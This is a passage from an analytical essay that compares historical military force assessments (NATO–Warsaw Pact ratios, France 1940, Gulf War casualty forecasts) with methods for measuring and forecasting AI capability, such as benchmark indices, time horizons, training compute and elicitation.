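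Converting divisions into ADEs took a great deal of expert judgement but only moved the ratio from 1.7 to 1.5. Decisions about which forces to count, and when, moved it much further. France was outside NATO's military structure, so the Pentagon's published comparison left it out, although it could have contributed up to 15 divisions. Of the Pact's 121 divisions for the central region, only 52 were fully ready for combat in peacetime. Estimates of the time needed to prepare the others and bring them from western and central Russia ran from just over two weeks to four months. Analysts using the same ADEs could therefore describe quite different wars, depending on which estimate they assumed.

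The Congressional Budget Office said its scores could not predict who would win, because they leave out training, supply, terrain, strategy and losses in combat. The office hoped that small errors in the weapon ratings would cancel out because the same ratings applied to both sides. That is plausible for an error the two sides share, such as a slightly generous weight for tanks. But leaving out supply affected the two sides differently, since NATO spent a larger share of its resources on supporting its units and the method gave it no credit for that. The 1.5 ratio was therefore probably too favourable to the Pact in this respect.

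The scores were more useful for comparing ways to spend money. Buying the newest weapons for American ground forces would have cost up to $48 billion through 2008 and reduced the Pact's advantage by 2%. Adding one American division would have cost about $41 billion and also reduced it by 2%. Most of the method's faults affected both options about equally, so a planner could learn from the comparison without believing that 1.5 was the true ratio.

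### The dispute of 1988 and 1989

Four American scholars argued over such ratios in the journal *International Security* in 1988 and 1989. John Mearsheimer thought the Pact's overall advantage was too small for a quick victory. He relied on the rule that an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage at the point of attack, and he expected NATO to shift forces quickly enough to keep the Pact from reaching it.

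Barry Posen thought the usual counts understated NATO's strength. Armored division equivalents (ADEs) measure weapons, on which the Warsaw Pact had spent a larger share of its money, but leave out the supply, command and training that NATO's members had paid for. When he gave NATO some credit for that spending, his calculations suggested that it had a reasonable chance of holding the line.

Joshua Epstein objected to the three-to-one rule itself. Attackers had often won with less, and a ratio taken on the first day can't show what happens as both armies lose men and the defender decides whether to stand or fall back. He proposed a mathematical model that followed the losses and withdrawals day by day.

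Eliot Cohen thought the optimists were far too confident. In his view, they relied on simple models and questionable public data, and paid too little attention to Soviet doctrine, surprise and the politics of an alliance whose members had to agree before it could mobilise. He wanted a broader net assessment, closer to the kind Marshall had called for in 1966.

The ratio alone couldn't settle this. The Congressional Budget Office credited the Pact with 75 ADEs and NATO with 49. If the Pact matches NATO along most of the front, 36 against 36, and sends its other 39 against the remaining 13, it has a three-to-one advantage on about a quarter of the front. If NATO notices in time and moves 10 ADEs to the threatened sector, the ratio there falls to 39 against 23, or 1.7 to one. A theatre-wide ratio of 1.5 could therefore lead to a breakthrough or a stalemate, depending on how fast NATO's governments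 and generals react.

Cohen was therefore right that the missing factors could decide the war. But nobody could say how much each factor was worth, which left room for almost any degree of pessimism. Mearsheimer, Posen and Epstein at least stated assumptions that a critic could change. *NATO-Warsaw Pact* (1988), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reviewed the views of experts who were closer to the optimists. These experts considered NATO's peacetime deterrent position good and doubted that the Pact would have a large manpower advantage if it attacked after little preparation. No war ever tested these estimates, just as none tested the 1963 recount.

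### How AI indices choose their weights

The tank-and-gun problem arises in an index of AI models whenever two models are good at different things. Suppose model A scores 90% on a programming test and 60% on a science test, while model B scores 70% and 85%. With equal weights, B leads 77.5 to 75. If programming counts double, A leads 80 to 75.

The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a well-known index of this kind, a weighted average of results on a set of benchmarks. Its weights, like the Army's 94 points for a tank, are judgements about what matters. A firm that only needs a model for programming should look at the programming score instead of the average.

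Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took a different approach, which also underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index published by Epoch AI. They drew on *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the people taking a test and the difficulty of its questions at the same time. In their version, the model's expected score on a benchmark is

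score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α*_b (*C*_m − *D*_b))

where *C*_m is the capability of model *m*, *D*_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and *α*_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

The estimates put GPT-4 at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. On an invented benchmark with difficulty 2.09 and slope 4, the formula gives them expected scores of 12%, 50% and 90%. All three would score near zero on a much harder benchmark and near 100% on a much easier one, so a single benchmark can separate models only within a narrow range of capability.

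Combining benchmarks makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. If GPT-4 took an old test and GPT-5 a new one, models that took both tests can link them, much as two chess players who have never met can be compared through common opponents. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They then estimated the model capabilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores.

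Epoch's weights come from data. Cold War analysts could not have derived theirs this way, because they had no record of battles between NATO and the Pact from which to estimate the value of a tank. But Epoch's method is fitted only to benchmark scores, so it can show whether a benchmark is a good guide to other benchmarks, but not whether any of the 38 is a good guide to office work.

The zero point and the size of a unit are also arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of an old common-sense test called WinoGrande. Epoch's public index uses larger numbers. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts Gemini 3 Pro at about 154 on that index, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. A model at 154 isn't 10% more capable than a model at 140, just as 22°C isn't 10% hotter than 20°C.

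### How much one number captures

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully describe a model. They measured how much it misses by comparing actual scores with those their formula gives. The formula accounted for 71% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. The remaining 19% to 29% is noise or specific to how a model does on a particular test. They had fitted the formula to the same scores, so these figures may overstate how well it works.

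The index's errors differ by developer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the programming test, than its general capability implied, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the two developers optimised for different things. A buyer who relied on the index alone would underestimate Claude at programming and overestimate it at tasks with images.

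*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which also tries to give each model one number, reports a typical error of 0.449 on a log-odds scale. If a model is expected to score 50% on a benchmark, a result anywhere from about 39% to 61% would therefore be unsurprising. The paper also pulls its least certain estimates towards the average of models released in the same month. This is generally sensible, but it will underestimate an exceptional new model until more scores come in.

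A single score ranks all models in one order, as armored division equivalents (ADEs) do for armies. But power may not be transitive (A can beat B and B can beat C without A beating C), and the best model for one job may not be the best for another.

Composite scores also affect judgements about the speed of progress. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the best score on its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, whereas growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October of that year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. The report found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, which it attributes to *reasoning models*, trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

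The direction is therefore fairly certain, but the amount is not. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has equal units, meaning units for which one more point always represents the same amount of improvement. Without them, a steady rise in real ability could look rapid on one scale and flat on another. Lewis is right about this, so forecasters should be wary of phrases like "twice as fast". An arbitrary scale can still be useful if its values predict something directly observable, such as which tasks a model completes.

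### Converting a time horizon to the reliability a job needs

To work out a time horizon, METR fits a *logistic curve* to a model's results on tasks of different lengths. The curve gives the probability *p* that the model completes a task of length *t*:

*p* = σ(*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the part in brackets is zero and *p* is 50%. In METR's figures from early 2026, GPT-5.2 had a horizon of nearly 6 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours. Both now have stronger successors.

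Few employers would hand over a task with a 50% chance of failure, so the horizon usually needs converting. The *odds* of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and *β* is the drop in the logarithm of the odds each time the task doubles in length. Suppose that *β* is 0.6 and the 50% horizon is 5 hours:

1. At 50% the odds are 1, and the natural logarithm of 1 is 0.
2. At 80% the odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the logarithm of 4 is 1.39.
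3. Gaining 1.39 at 0.6 per halving takes 1.39/0.6 = 2.3 halvings.
4. Halving 5 hours 2.3 times means dividing by about 5, which leaves 1 hour.

The same model's horizon can therefore be correctly given as 5 hours or 1 hour, depending on the reliability required. At 95% reliability it is 10 minutes, and at 99% it is about a minute and a half.

The last two figures are less reliable because they depend on the shape of the curve far from the middle. If one task in every fifty were badly specified, 99% would be unattainable at any task length. The slope also matters a lot. If *β* is 0.4, the 80% horizon is 27 minutes instead of an hour, and if *β* is 1.0, it is nearly two hours. Readers therefore need the slope as well as the headline horizon to do the conversion.

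A model can also complete some tasks longer than its horizon. With the 0.6 slope, the model with a 5-hour horizon completes 35% of 10-hour tasks and 23% of 20-hour tasks. A forecaster who takes 5 hours to be the longest task the model can do will badly underestimate it in work where someone can recognise a good result among several attempts and discard the others.

Ho and colleagues tested how well their index predicts METR's time horizon. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models that METR had measured and checked it on the rest, where the index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The median for individual benchmarks was 62%. SWE-bench Verified, which seems as if it should be closely related, predicted horizons worse than guessing the average would have. The best argument for a composite is that this one predicted horizons better than most of the benchmarks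 it combines.

The conversion also shows that a small difference in scores can correspond to a large difference in horizon. In late 2025 the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of one another on the capability scale, and by the fitted line, a lead of 0.2 units would correspond to a horizon twice as long. Small uncertainties on the index also grow quickly when projected forward. Ho and colleagues extended the trend of 0.55 units a year to October 2028 and got a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks that itself assumes the trend continues.

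### Training compute as an input count

*Training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, is the nearest thing in AI to a count of divisions. Outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips and the length of the training run, even before anyone has tested the model. Bigger training runs have generally produced better models, so forecasters have used compute to predict capability and governments have used it to decide which models to regulate.

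In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed figures that weaken compute as a guide to capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were among the most capable in the world at release. Public estimates had typically been too high because people inferred the amount of compute from how good the models were. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, though he still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

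The word "most" allows exceptions, so the statement would still be true if Anthropic's largest models had used more, as another user of the forum LessWrong pointed out in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). According to backslashN, the count does include the later stages of training. They worry that international agreements based on monitoring large computing centres would miss dangerous models trained in smaller ones.

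Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer in 2026 could use a thirty-sixth of the training operations, or about 3 × 10²⁴, to match a model that took 10²⁶ in 2024. More capable models therefore fall below a fixed threshold every year. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish made this point about a threshold of 10²⁶, which the company had supported as a starting point for a Californian law. Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June.

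*Pretraining loss* is a step closer to capability. In *pretraining*, the first and usually largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. This registers improvements in algorithms as well as in computing power, but it leaves out *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as programming and is rewarded for success. The Japanese site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), reproduced some of Kaplan's comparisons, which set loss beside Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index:

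| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss but are 22 points apart in capability. The trend for Anthropic's best models was about 13.6 points a year, according to a fit quoted in the discussion of *Over eight months of progress in two*. At that rate, 22 points is more than a year and a half of progress. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but only the third-highest capability, so ranking them by loss would have overrated GPT-4.5 and underrated o3.

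The trend in loss can also change faster than a forecaster expects. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. The logarithm of *perplexity*, another way of expressing loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A 2025 forecast that extended the earlier trend would have greatly underestimated the fall in loss. It is less clear how wrong the forecast would have been about capability, partly because OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and models may have improved more on code than on other text.

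OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better. Kaplan objects that a company could stay within a limit on loss by moving its effort into reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. It could also alter its measured loss by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test. Each developer measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' losses are falling but can't tell which company's model has the lower loss.

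## How a force or a model is used, from France in 1940 to AI elicitation

In May 1940, Germany attacked an alliance that had more divisions, guns and tanks, and defeated it in six weeks. Marshall used this campaign as his example of what counting forces leaves out. The outcome depended largely on force employment, or how each army used what it had. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is elicitation, and better elicitation has more than doubled some models' scores on the same test.

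### The forces of May 1940

The tank figures below come from the German historian Karl-Heinz Frieser, as cited by Ng in *The Twenty Years Armistice and the “Mechanical Force”*. The figures for divisions and total aircraft come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Fall of France* (2018), and those for modern fighters come from HistoryNet.

| What is counted | Allies | Germany | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
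| Divisions in the west | 151 | 135 | 1.1 |
| Artillery pieces | about 14,000 | 7,378 | 1.9 |
| Tanks, total (French only) | 4,100 | about 2,500 | 1.6 |
| Tanks at the front (French only) | 3,254 | 2,439 | 1.3 |
| Combat aircraft, total (French only) | 4,360 | 3,270 | 1.3 |
| Modern fighters for the campaign | under 920 | about 1,250 | 0.7 |

The 151 Allied divisions were 104 French, 22 Belgian, 13 British, 10 Dutch and 2 Polish. Three British divisions were labour divisions with little training and few weapons, but 42 German divisions were reserve divisions. Ng grades the divisions by quality and counts 35 first-rate and 24 second-rate ones on each side. Sorting good units from bad, which helped so much with the Soviet army in 1963, would therefore not have revealed a German advantage.

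Only the aircraft comparison changes on closer inspection. France had more combat aircraft than Germany, but only a quarter of them, about 1,090, were in operational units on the Western Front. The totals are also disputed, since Ng gives each side about 3,500. A careful analyst would have given Germany the advantage in the air and the Allies the advantage in artillery, and would have had no reason to expect France to collapse.

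### What each side expected

The French and British commanders expected to hold. Maurice Gamelin, the French commander-in-chief, said in February 1940 that he would give the Germans a billion francs if they would do him the favour of attacking. But he did not expect to win soon. According to *Trying Not to Lose It* (Shuster, 2023), the Allies planned to defend for about two years while they built up their forces, and Gamelin wanted no decisive action before 1941.

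German generals were hardly more hopeful about a quick win. In October 1939, Halder, the chief of the General Staff, proposed an advance through Belgium that would push the Allies back to the River Somme and leave the main attack on France until 1942. When Hitler asked for an armoured breakthrough like the one in Poland, Halder and the army's commander replied that such tactics would not work against a first-rate army. Frieser (2022) argues in *Blitzkrieg-Legende* that the German leadership expected years of fighting and planned the economy for it.

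*Ernest May, 'Strange Victory'*, a University of Sydney review of a book on the campaign, points out that generals nearly always want more men and more time. Their doubts alone therefore don't prove that the odds were against Germany. Halder's doubts are better evidence than most because he built them into a plan.

Hitler correctly predicted a six-week campaign. The Sydney review describes him dismissing technical briefings and judging the French and British by their leaders' will to fight. That approach isn't reliable for forecasting, since he was just as confident about the Soviet Union a year later and was wrong.

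### How the Allies lost

Gamelin's own count of divisions helped cause the defeat. He believed France had too few to face Germany alone, so he wanted the 22 Belgian and 10 Dutch divisions on his side. Both countries were neutral and would not let his troops in before a German attack. He therefore planned to rush into Belgium as soon as the Germans moved and meet them along the River Dyle.

In March 1940, Gamelin extended the plan to Breda in the Netherlands, so that his Seventh Army could join up with the Dutch. The Seventh Army contained some of the best and most mobile French divisions and had been part of the general reserve. Alphonse Georges, who commanded the north-eastern front, objected that the main German attack might come in the centre, where the French would then have too few troops to meet it. Gamelin overruled him. He had given up much of his reserve to gain the Dutch army's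 ten divisions, and that army surrendered on the fifth day of the campaign.

The Germans had meanwhile moved their main attack south. Their new plan sent seven of the ten *panzer* (armoured) divisions through the Ardennes, a region of wooded hills that French commanders thought almost impassable for a large force. A weaker attack on Belgium and the Netherlands would draw the Allies north. Gamelin had put some of his worst divisions behind the Ardennes, along the River Meuse near Sedan. They were made up of older reservists with little equipment.

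The attack began on 10 May, and the Allied armies advanced into Belgium almost exactly as planned. On 12 May tanks from Heinz Guderian's panzer corps came out of the Ardennes at Sedan, where about 60,000 Germans faced about 20,000 French. The best Allied troops were already fighting some 240 kilometres to the north.

Charles Huntziger, whose French Second Army held Sedan, assumed the Germans could not cross the Meuse before 18 May, because his own army would have needed that long, but Guderian crossed on 13 May. Byford, in *The Battle of France, May 1940*, calls this mirror-imaging, which means assuming an opponent will act as you would.

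French orders also travelled slowly. Gamelin refused to use radio, so his headquarters relied on telephone lines, motorcycle couriers and visits. Most French tanks had no radio either, while German tank crews could receive orders on the move. German officers could act on their own judgement, and Guderian later wrote that nobody had told him what to do after he crossed the river. He turned west and reached the Channel on 20 May, cutting off the Allied armies in Belgium.

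The Germans flew each fighter far more often than the French did. French fighter units averaged 0.9 sorties (single flights by one aircraft) a day per fighter, against 4.0 for the Germans. The fleets were close in size, with 764 French fighters and 836 of Germany's main single-engine type. At those rates, they would fly about 690 and 3,340 sorties a day, a German advantage of nearly five to one. When Georges's headquarters ordered the bombers to concentrate on Sedan, a subordinate ignored the order and sent two-thirds of the air support to Belgium. Byford counts 814 German sorties and 250 Allied ones over the German bridgehead.

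### The arithmetic of concentration

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published a simple model in 1914 of why concentration pays. Suppose that two forces of sizes *A* and *B* shoot at each other, and that every unit can aim at any enemy unit. Each side then loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemies still shooting:

d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

Here *a* and *b* measure how effective one unit of each side is. Dividing the first equation by the second and integrating shows that one quantity stays the same throughout the battle:

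*aA*² − *bB*² = constant

Under the *Lanchester square law*, a force's fighting strength is its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, because a larger force both fires more and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

When a force of 140 units fights one of 100 and the units are equally effective, the outcome depends on how many fight at once. If all 140 fight together, the larger force destroys the smaller one and has about 98 units left, which is the square root of 9,600 (140² − 100²).

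Now suppose that the 100 meet the 140 as two separate halves of 70:

1. Against the first half, 100² − 70² = 5,100, which leaves the smaller force with 71 units.
2. Against the second half, 5,100 − 70² = 200, which leaves it with 14.

The force of 100 wins both battles. Splitting an army into equal halves cuts its strength by half, so a split army needs 142 units to beat 100. To beat all 140 at once, the force of 100 would need units about twice as effective as its opponent's.

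The law holds only if everyone can shoot at everyone. In a narrow pass where soldiers fight one against one, 140 beat 100 with 40 left over, and splitting the force makes no difference. Using the law also requires knowing which units will meet. If 151 Allied divisions and 135 equally good German ones all fought together, it would predict an Allied victory with 68 divisions left.

For the local numbers at Sedan, 60,000 Germans against 20,000 French, Lanchester's square law predicts the right winner but describes the battle badly. It gives 3,400 German losses and the destruction of every French unit. In fact, the Germans had about 5,000 killed and wounded there in six days, and the French lost perhaps a quarter of their men, including prisoners. Much of the French line broke after hours of bombing, when soldiers heard a rumour of tanks that had not yet crossed the river. The Germans were so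 strong at Sedan because they had concentrated their forces there, but the French collapsed so quickly partly because of panic.

### Four explanations of the defeat

Marc Bloch, a historian who had served as a French staff officer, wrote his account within months of the defeat. He blamed the high command above all, and called the German victory a triumph of intellect. He also blamed a divided society, and this combination became the usual explanation. Robert Doughty, an American military historian, put more weight on doctrine in *The Seeds of Disaster* (1985). The French had trained for the *methodical battle*, in which senior commanders controlled each step and artillery prepared the way. An army trained this way could not improvise when the Germans disrupted its timetable.

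Ernest May argued in *Strange Victory* (2000) that the French could well have won, and that they lost through a few avoidable errors, chiefly in intelligence. Reports of German forces gathering opposite the Ardennes had reached Paris, but no one had the job of putting them together. Frieser attributes the speed of the German advance to commanders such as Guderian, who went further than their superiors wanted. He rejects the idea that the Germans had a master plan for a lightning war.

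These explanations are more compatible than the disagreements over them suggest, but a forecaster in April 1940 could have used some more easily than others. The forecaster could have studied doctrine in manuals and exercises, and seen France's neglect of radio in its budgets, which gave communications equipment about 0.15% of military spending between 1923 and 1939. But there was no way to check in advance whether Guderian would obey an order to stop. His superior, Ewald von Kleist, gave him that order on 17 May and briefly removed him from command.

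### Whether the Germans were lucky

A surprising result may mean that the estimate was bad or that something unlikely happened, and one campaign can't fully settle which. Suppose, with invented figures, that a quick French collapse had a 5% chance if the counts were a good guide and a 40% chance if they left out something important. A reader who thought these two possibilities equally likely beforehand should afterwards think the second eight times as likely as the first. If the chances were 20% and 40%, the second would be only twice as likely.

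There is a good case that luck helped Germany win. In January 1940, a German aircraft came down in Belgium carrying plans for an attack through that country, and in February the Germans adopted the Ardennes plan. If they had attacked in the autumn of 1939, as Hitler first wanted, they would have run into the strongest Allied armies. French armour did well against German tanks at Hannut on 13 May, and French troops stopped a German attack at Gembloux over the next two days. Ernest May concluded that if the war had been fought where the French expected, it would have gone much more as they had predicted.

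A 2001 review of May's book in The New York Review of Books objects that he changes one event and assumes the rest would have followed. The German tanks at Hannut were mostly light ones, and a French success there would still have left Gamelin with no proper reserve, poor supplies and a slow chain of command. The Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940*, a combative essay against Frieser, adds that a long run of chance events was unlikely to have favoured one side every time. That argument is weakened by the links between the events. Once Guderian was across the Meuse, confusion in the French headquarters made his next success more likely.

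The details of the campaign are better evidence than its result. French commanders were wrong about where the main attack would come, how fast an army could cross the Ardennes, when it could cross the Meuse and how quickly they could move their own troops. These errors all concerned how the two sides would use their forces, and several people had warned of them. The British writer B. H. Liddell Hart had visited the Ardennes in 1928 and found good roads. On 30 April 1940, the French military attaché in Bern named Sedan as the likely centre of the attack.

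Luck probably decided how complete the German victory was. But the force counts were the same whether the Germans attacked through Belgium, where the Allies might have stopped them, or through the Ardennes, where they broke through. An estimate that was the same for both routes would have been poor even if the Germans had chosen Belgium.

A summary by the Royal Australian Air Force notes that the German air force also read too much into the victory in France and overestimated itself, which hurt it badly in the Battle of Britain that summer.

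### The same model under different testers

A French tank counts the same whether it is attached to an infantry regiment or part of a massed division. Similarly, the same AI model can answer in one short reply or work for a day with a search engine, a computer and a program that reports its mistakes. A tester who tries only the short reply will usually underestimate what the model can do with more time and tools.

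Elicitation can give a model tools, which let it run a calculation instead of guessing, and a scaffold, which can store notes so that a long job doesn't depend on what fits in the model's context. Several copies of the model can also share a job. Extra training on similar tasks, called *fine-tuning*, changes the model itself, usually at a small fraction of the cost of the original training.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues measured the value of such methods by how much more training compute a model would need to improve by the same amount without them. Most of the methods they surveyed were equivalent to more than five times the training compute, and some to more than 20 times. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a factor of five equals roughly 11 months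 of algorithmic progress, and a factor of 20 roughly 20 months.

Those figures describe the models of 2023. Developers have since trained their models to reason at length and use tools, so newer models already have part of the earlier gain before a tester does anything. The factors also can't simply be multiplied together, because two methods may correct the same mistakes.

### Gains measured since 2025

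Anthropic published two scores for some of its models on SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 62.3% with the standard method and 70.3% with one that used more compute. In the second method, the model attempted each repair several times, the scaffold discarded attempts that broke existing tests, and another model chose among the rest. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, a similar method raised the score from 77.2% to 82.0%. In both cases, the extra compute removed about a fifth of the failures.

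Harder problems have shown larger effects. Huang and Yang (2025) tested three models on the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. When they took the best of 32 answers to each problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok 4 scored 21.4% and GPT-5 scored 38.1%. They then put each model in a loop in which it wrote a proof, looked for errors, corrected them and checked again. Each model solved five of the six problems this way. Six problems are a small sample, and mathematical proofs are easier to check than most work, but a forecaster who had seen only the first scores would have badly underestimated all three models.

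A larger budget can buy a similar gain. The organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition based on visual puzzles, reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% of a hard set at $0.81 per puzzle. A scaffold from the company Poetiq, which had the model write and revise its solutions, raised this to 54% at about $31 per puzzle. The model solved 1.7 times as many puzzles at 38 times the cost per puzzle. Whether the extra solutions justify the cost depends on their value, but the model had the capability to produce them in both cases.

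More effort at elicitation does not always help. In early 2026, METR replaced its own fairly simple scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, two widely used programming products, and found no clear increase in the models' time horizons. Epoch AI's models still fell far short of the human training method after costly experiments. In Kelly and colleagues' exam, extra reasoning reduced visual errors much less than text errors. Thinking longer may not help a model that has misread a diagram.

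Teams of agents can do worse than a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single agents with teams organised in several ways. On financial analysis that could be divided into parts, a team with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Communicating took effort that a single agent could have put into the task.

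Lanchester's law, under which doubling a force quadruples its strength, has no real counterpart for AI agents. Doubling their number may even reduce their strength. Extra attempts help mainly when someone can recognise the right answer. If a model succeeds on 20% of independent attempts, ten attempts will include at least one success 89% of the time. The overall success rate is then 89% with a perfect checker, but 54% with one that finds the right answer in only 60% of the cases that include one.

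Forecasts based on weak elicitation are too low for a determined, well-funded user, while those based on strong elicitation are too high for everyone else. A firm that buys a model because of an 82% score and then uses it in the ordinary way should expect closer to 77%, even if its work is exactly like the test. An analyst could study the habits of France's single high command, but a popular model has millions of users, from beginners to teams of engineers, so a forecaster can't assume one level of skill.

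### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The *Riemann hypothesis*, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The community that maintains Lean certified the proof the next day.

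Alpöge guided the approach at first, but near the end "Claude far outpaced me", according to a description quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge could judge which ideas were worth pursuing, and Lean could reject a false step however convincing it looked. Few users could have made those judgments, and few kinds of work have a check like Lean.

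A forecast based on earlier test scores would have had the right direction but fallen far short. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six Olympiad problems. Contestants get four and a half hours for three problems, or an hour and a half for each. If the length of problem that models could solve had then doubled every four months, it would have reached 24 hours by November 2026. Mathematicians had by then been working on the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years.

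The time horizon is hard to apply to such a problem, because no person had ever finished it. Epoch AI's test of invention would have misled a forecaster more directly. It appeared in October 2026, six weeks before the proof, and showed models doing poorly at finding something new. But it tested different models on a different kind of problem, and they had no proof checker to confirm when they had succeeded.

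Even so, a model with a low average score can have a rare, spectacular success. On the logistic curve for time horizons, with a horizon of 24 hours and the slope of 0.6 used earlier, a model has a 2% chance of completing a task that would take a person 2,000 hours, about a year of work. With 100 independent attempts and a perfect checker, the chance of at least one success is 88%. The real figure would be lower, since attempts at the same problem tend to fail for the same reasons, and the curve is unreliable so far from the 50% point. The calculation still shows why a forecaster interested in discoveries should consider rare successes as well as the 50% point.

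A forecaster would be equally wrong to expect similar results on every open problem. To estimate a success rate, the forecaster would need to know how many comparable problems people had attempted with the same model, skill and budget, and how many attempts had failed. The proof establishes that Claude could do this with Alpöge's help, but not how much of that help it needed. Testers could study that by having the same model work on a new problem with an expert, with a graduate student and alone.

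### What to vary and what to report

The computing budget is the easiest condition for a tester to vary. Suppose that at $1 per task, model A passes 50% of a test and model B passes 42%, but at $100 per task, A passes 54% and B passes 70%. A report that gave only the $1 scores would be accurate, but it would mislead anyone who could spend more per task.

How the score changes with spending also matters. If a model scores 40% at $1, 52% at $10 and 64% at $100, then 64% is only a lower bound on what it can do. If it scores 40%, 60% and 61%, spending more in the same way will probably add little. A better scaffold might still help, so the tester should try at least two that work differently. The tester should also compare one agent with a team, and one attempt with several, and report who or what picked the final answer.

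Testers should also report how much effort they put in. "Two engineers spent three weeks improving the scaffold, and the score rose one point in the last week" is much more informative than "we used a standard scaffold". It also helps to run the test once with an expert guiding the model and once with an ordinary user.

The forecaster can then specify who will use the model. For an office that will use it as it comes, the ordinary score is the better starting point. For a laboratory or a government with a large budget, the forecaster should start from the best score anyone has obtained and allow for a higher one, especially if scores were still rising when the testers stopped. Gamelin also needed two estimates, one in case the German army attacked where he expected and one in case it looked for his weakest divisions.

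## The opponent and the gap in skill, from Iraq in 1991 to AI cyber tests

In 1940, the two sides had similar strength on paper, and how each used its forces decided the campaign. In 1991, an American-led coalition fought Iraq, and most forecasters expected it to win. They disagreed about how many Americans would be killed or wounded, and most of their figures were at least five times too high. They had overrated the Iraqi army and underestimated how much a large gap in skill can affect a battle. People who test AI on cyberattacks have recently made a similar mistake by underestimating the attacker.

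### The forecasts and the outcome

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The coalition began bombing on 17 January 1991, attacked on the ground on 24 February, and stopped about 100 hours later.

The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* traces the American casualty estimates. In September 1990, a news magazine reported that the Pentagon expected 20,000 to 30,000 dead and wounded, a figure that other journalists attributed to its computer models. The estimate was probably based on a frontal attack by one army corps and a Marine force. It hardly changed even after General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, got a second corps and permission to go around the Iraqi flank. His medical planners still expected 20,000 casualties in December, and in mid-February the Army was forecasting 20,000 in the first five days.

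Three scholars from the NATO dispute of 1988 and 1989 also made forecasts. Barry Posen applied casualty rates from Normandy in 1944 and Israel's wars of 1967 and 1973 to a frontal attack lasting about 20 days. Joshua Epstein used his mathematical model, and John Mearsheimer compared the quality of the two armies without a model. Trevor Dupuy, a retired colonel who built combat models from records of past battles, gave Congress a forecast for each of several possible plans. Claudio Cioffi-Revilla, a political scientist at the University of Colorado, forecast combatant deaths on all sides from data on earlier wars involving great powers.

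| Forecast | Killed | Wounded | Killed and wounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon models, as reported | not given | not given | 20,000–30,000 |
| Military medical planners | 7,000 | 13,000 | 20,000 |
| Posen | 1,000 at the low end | 3,000 at the low end | 4,000–10,000 |
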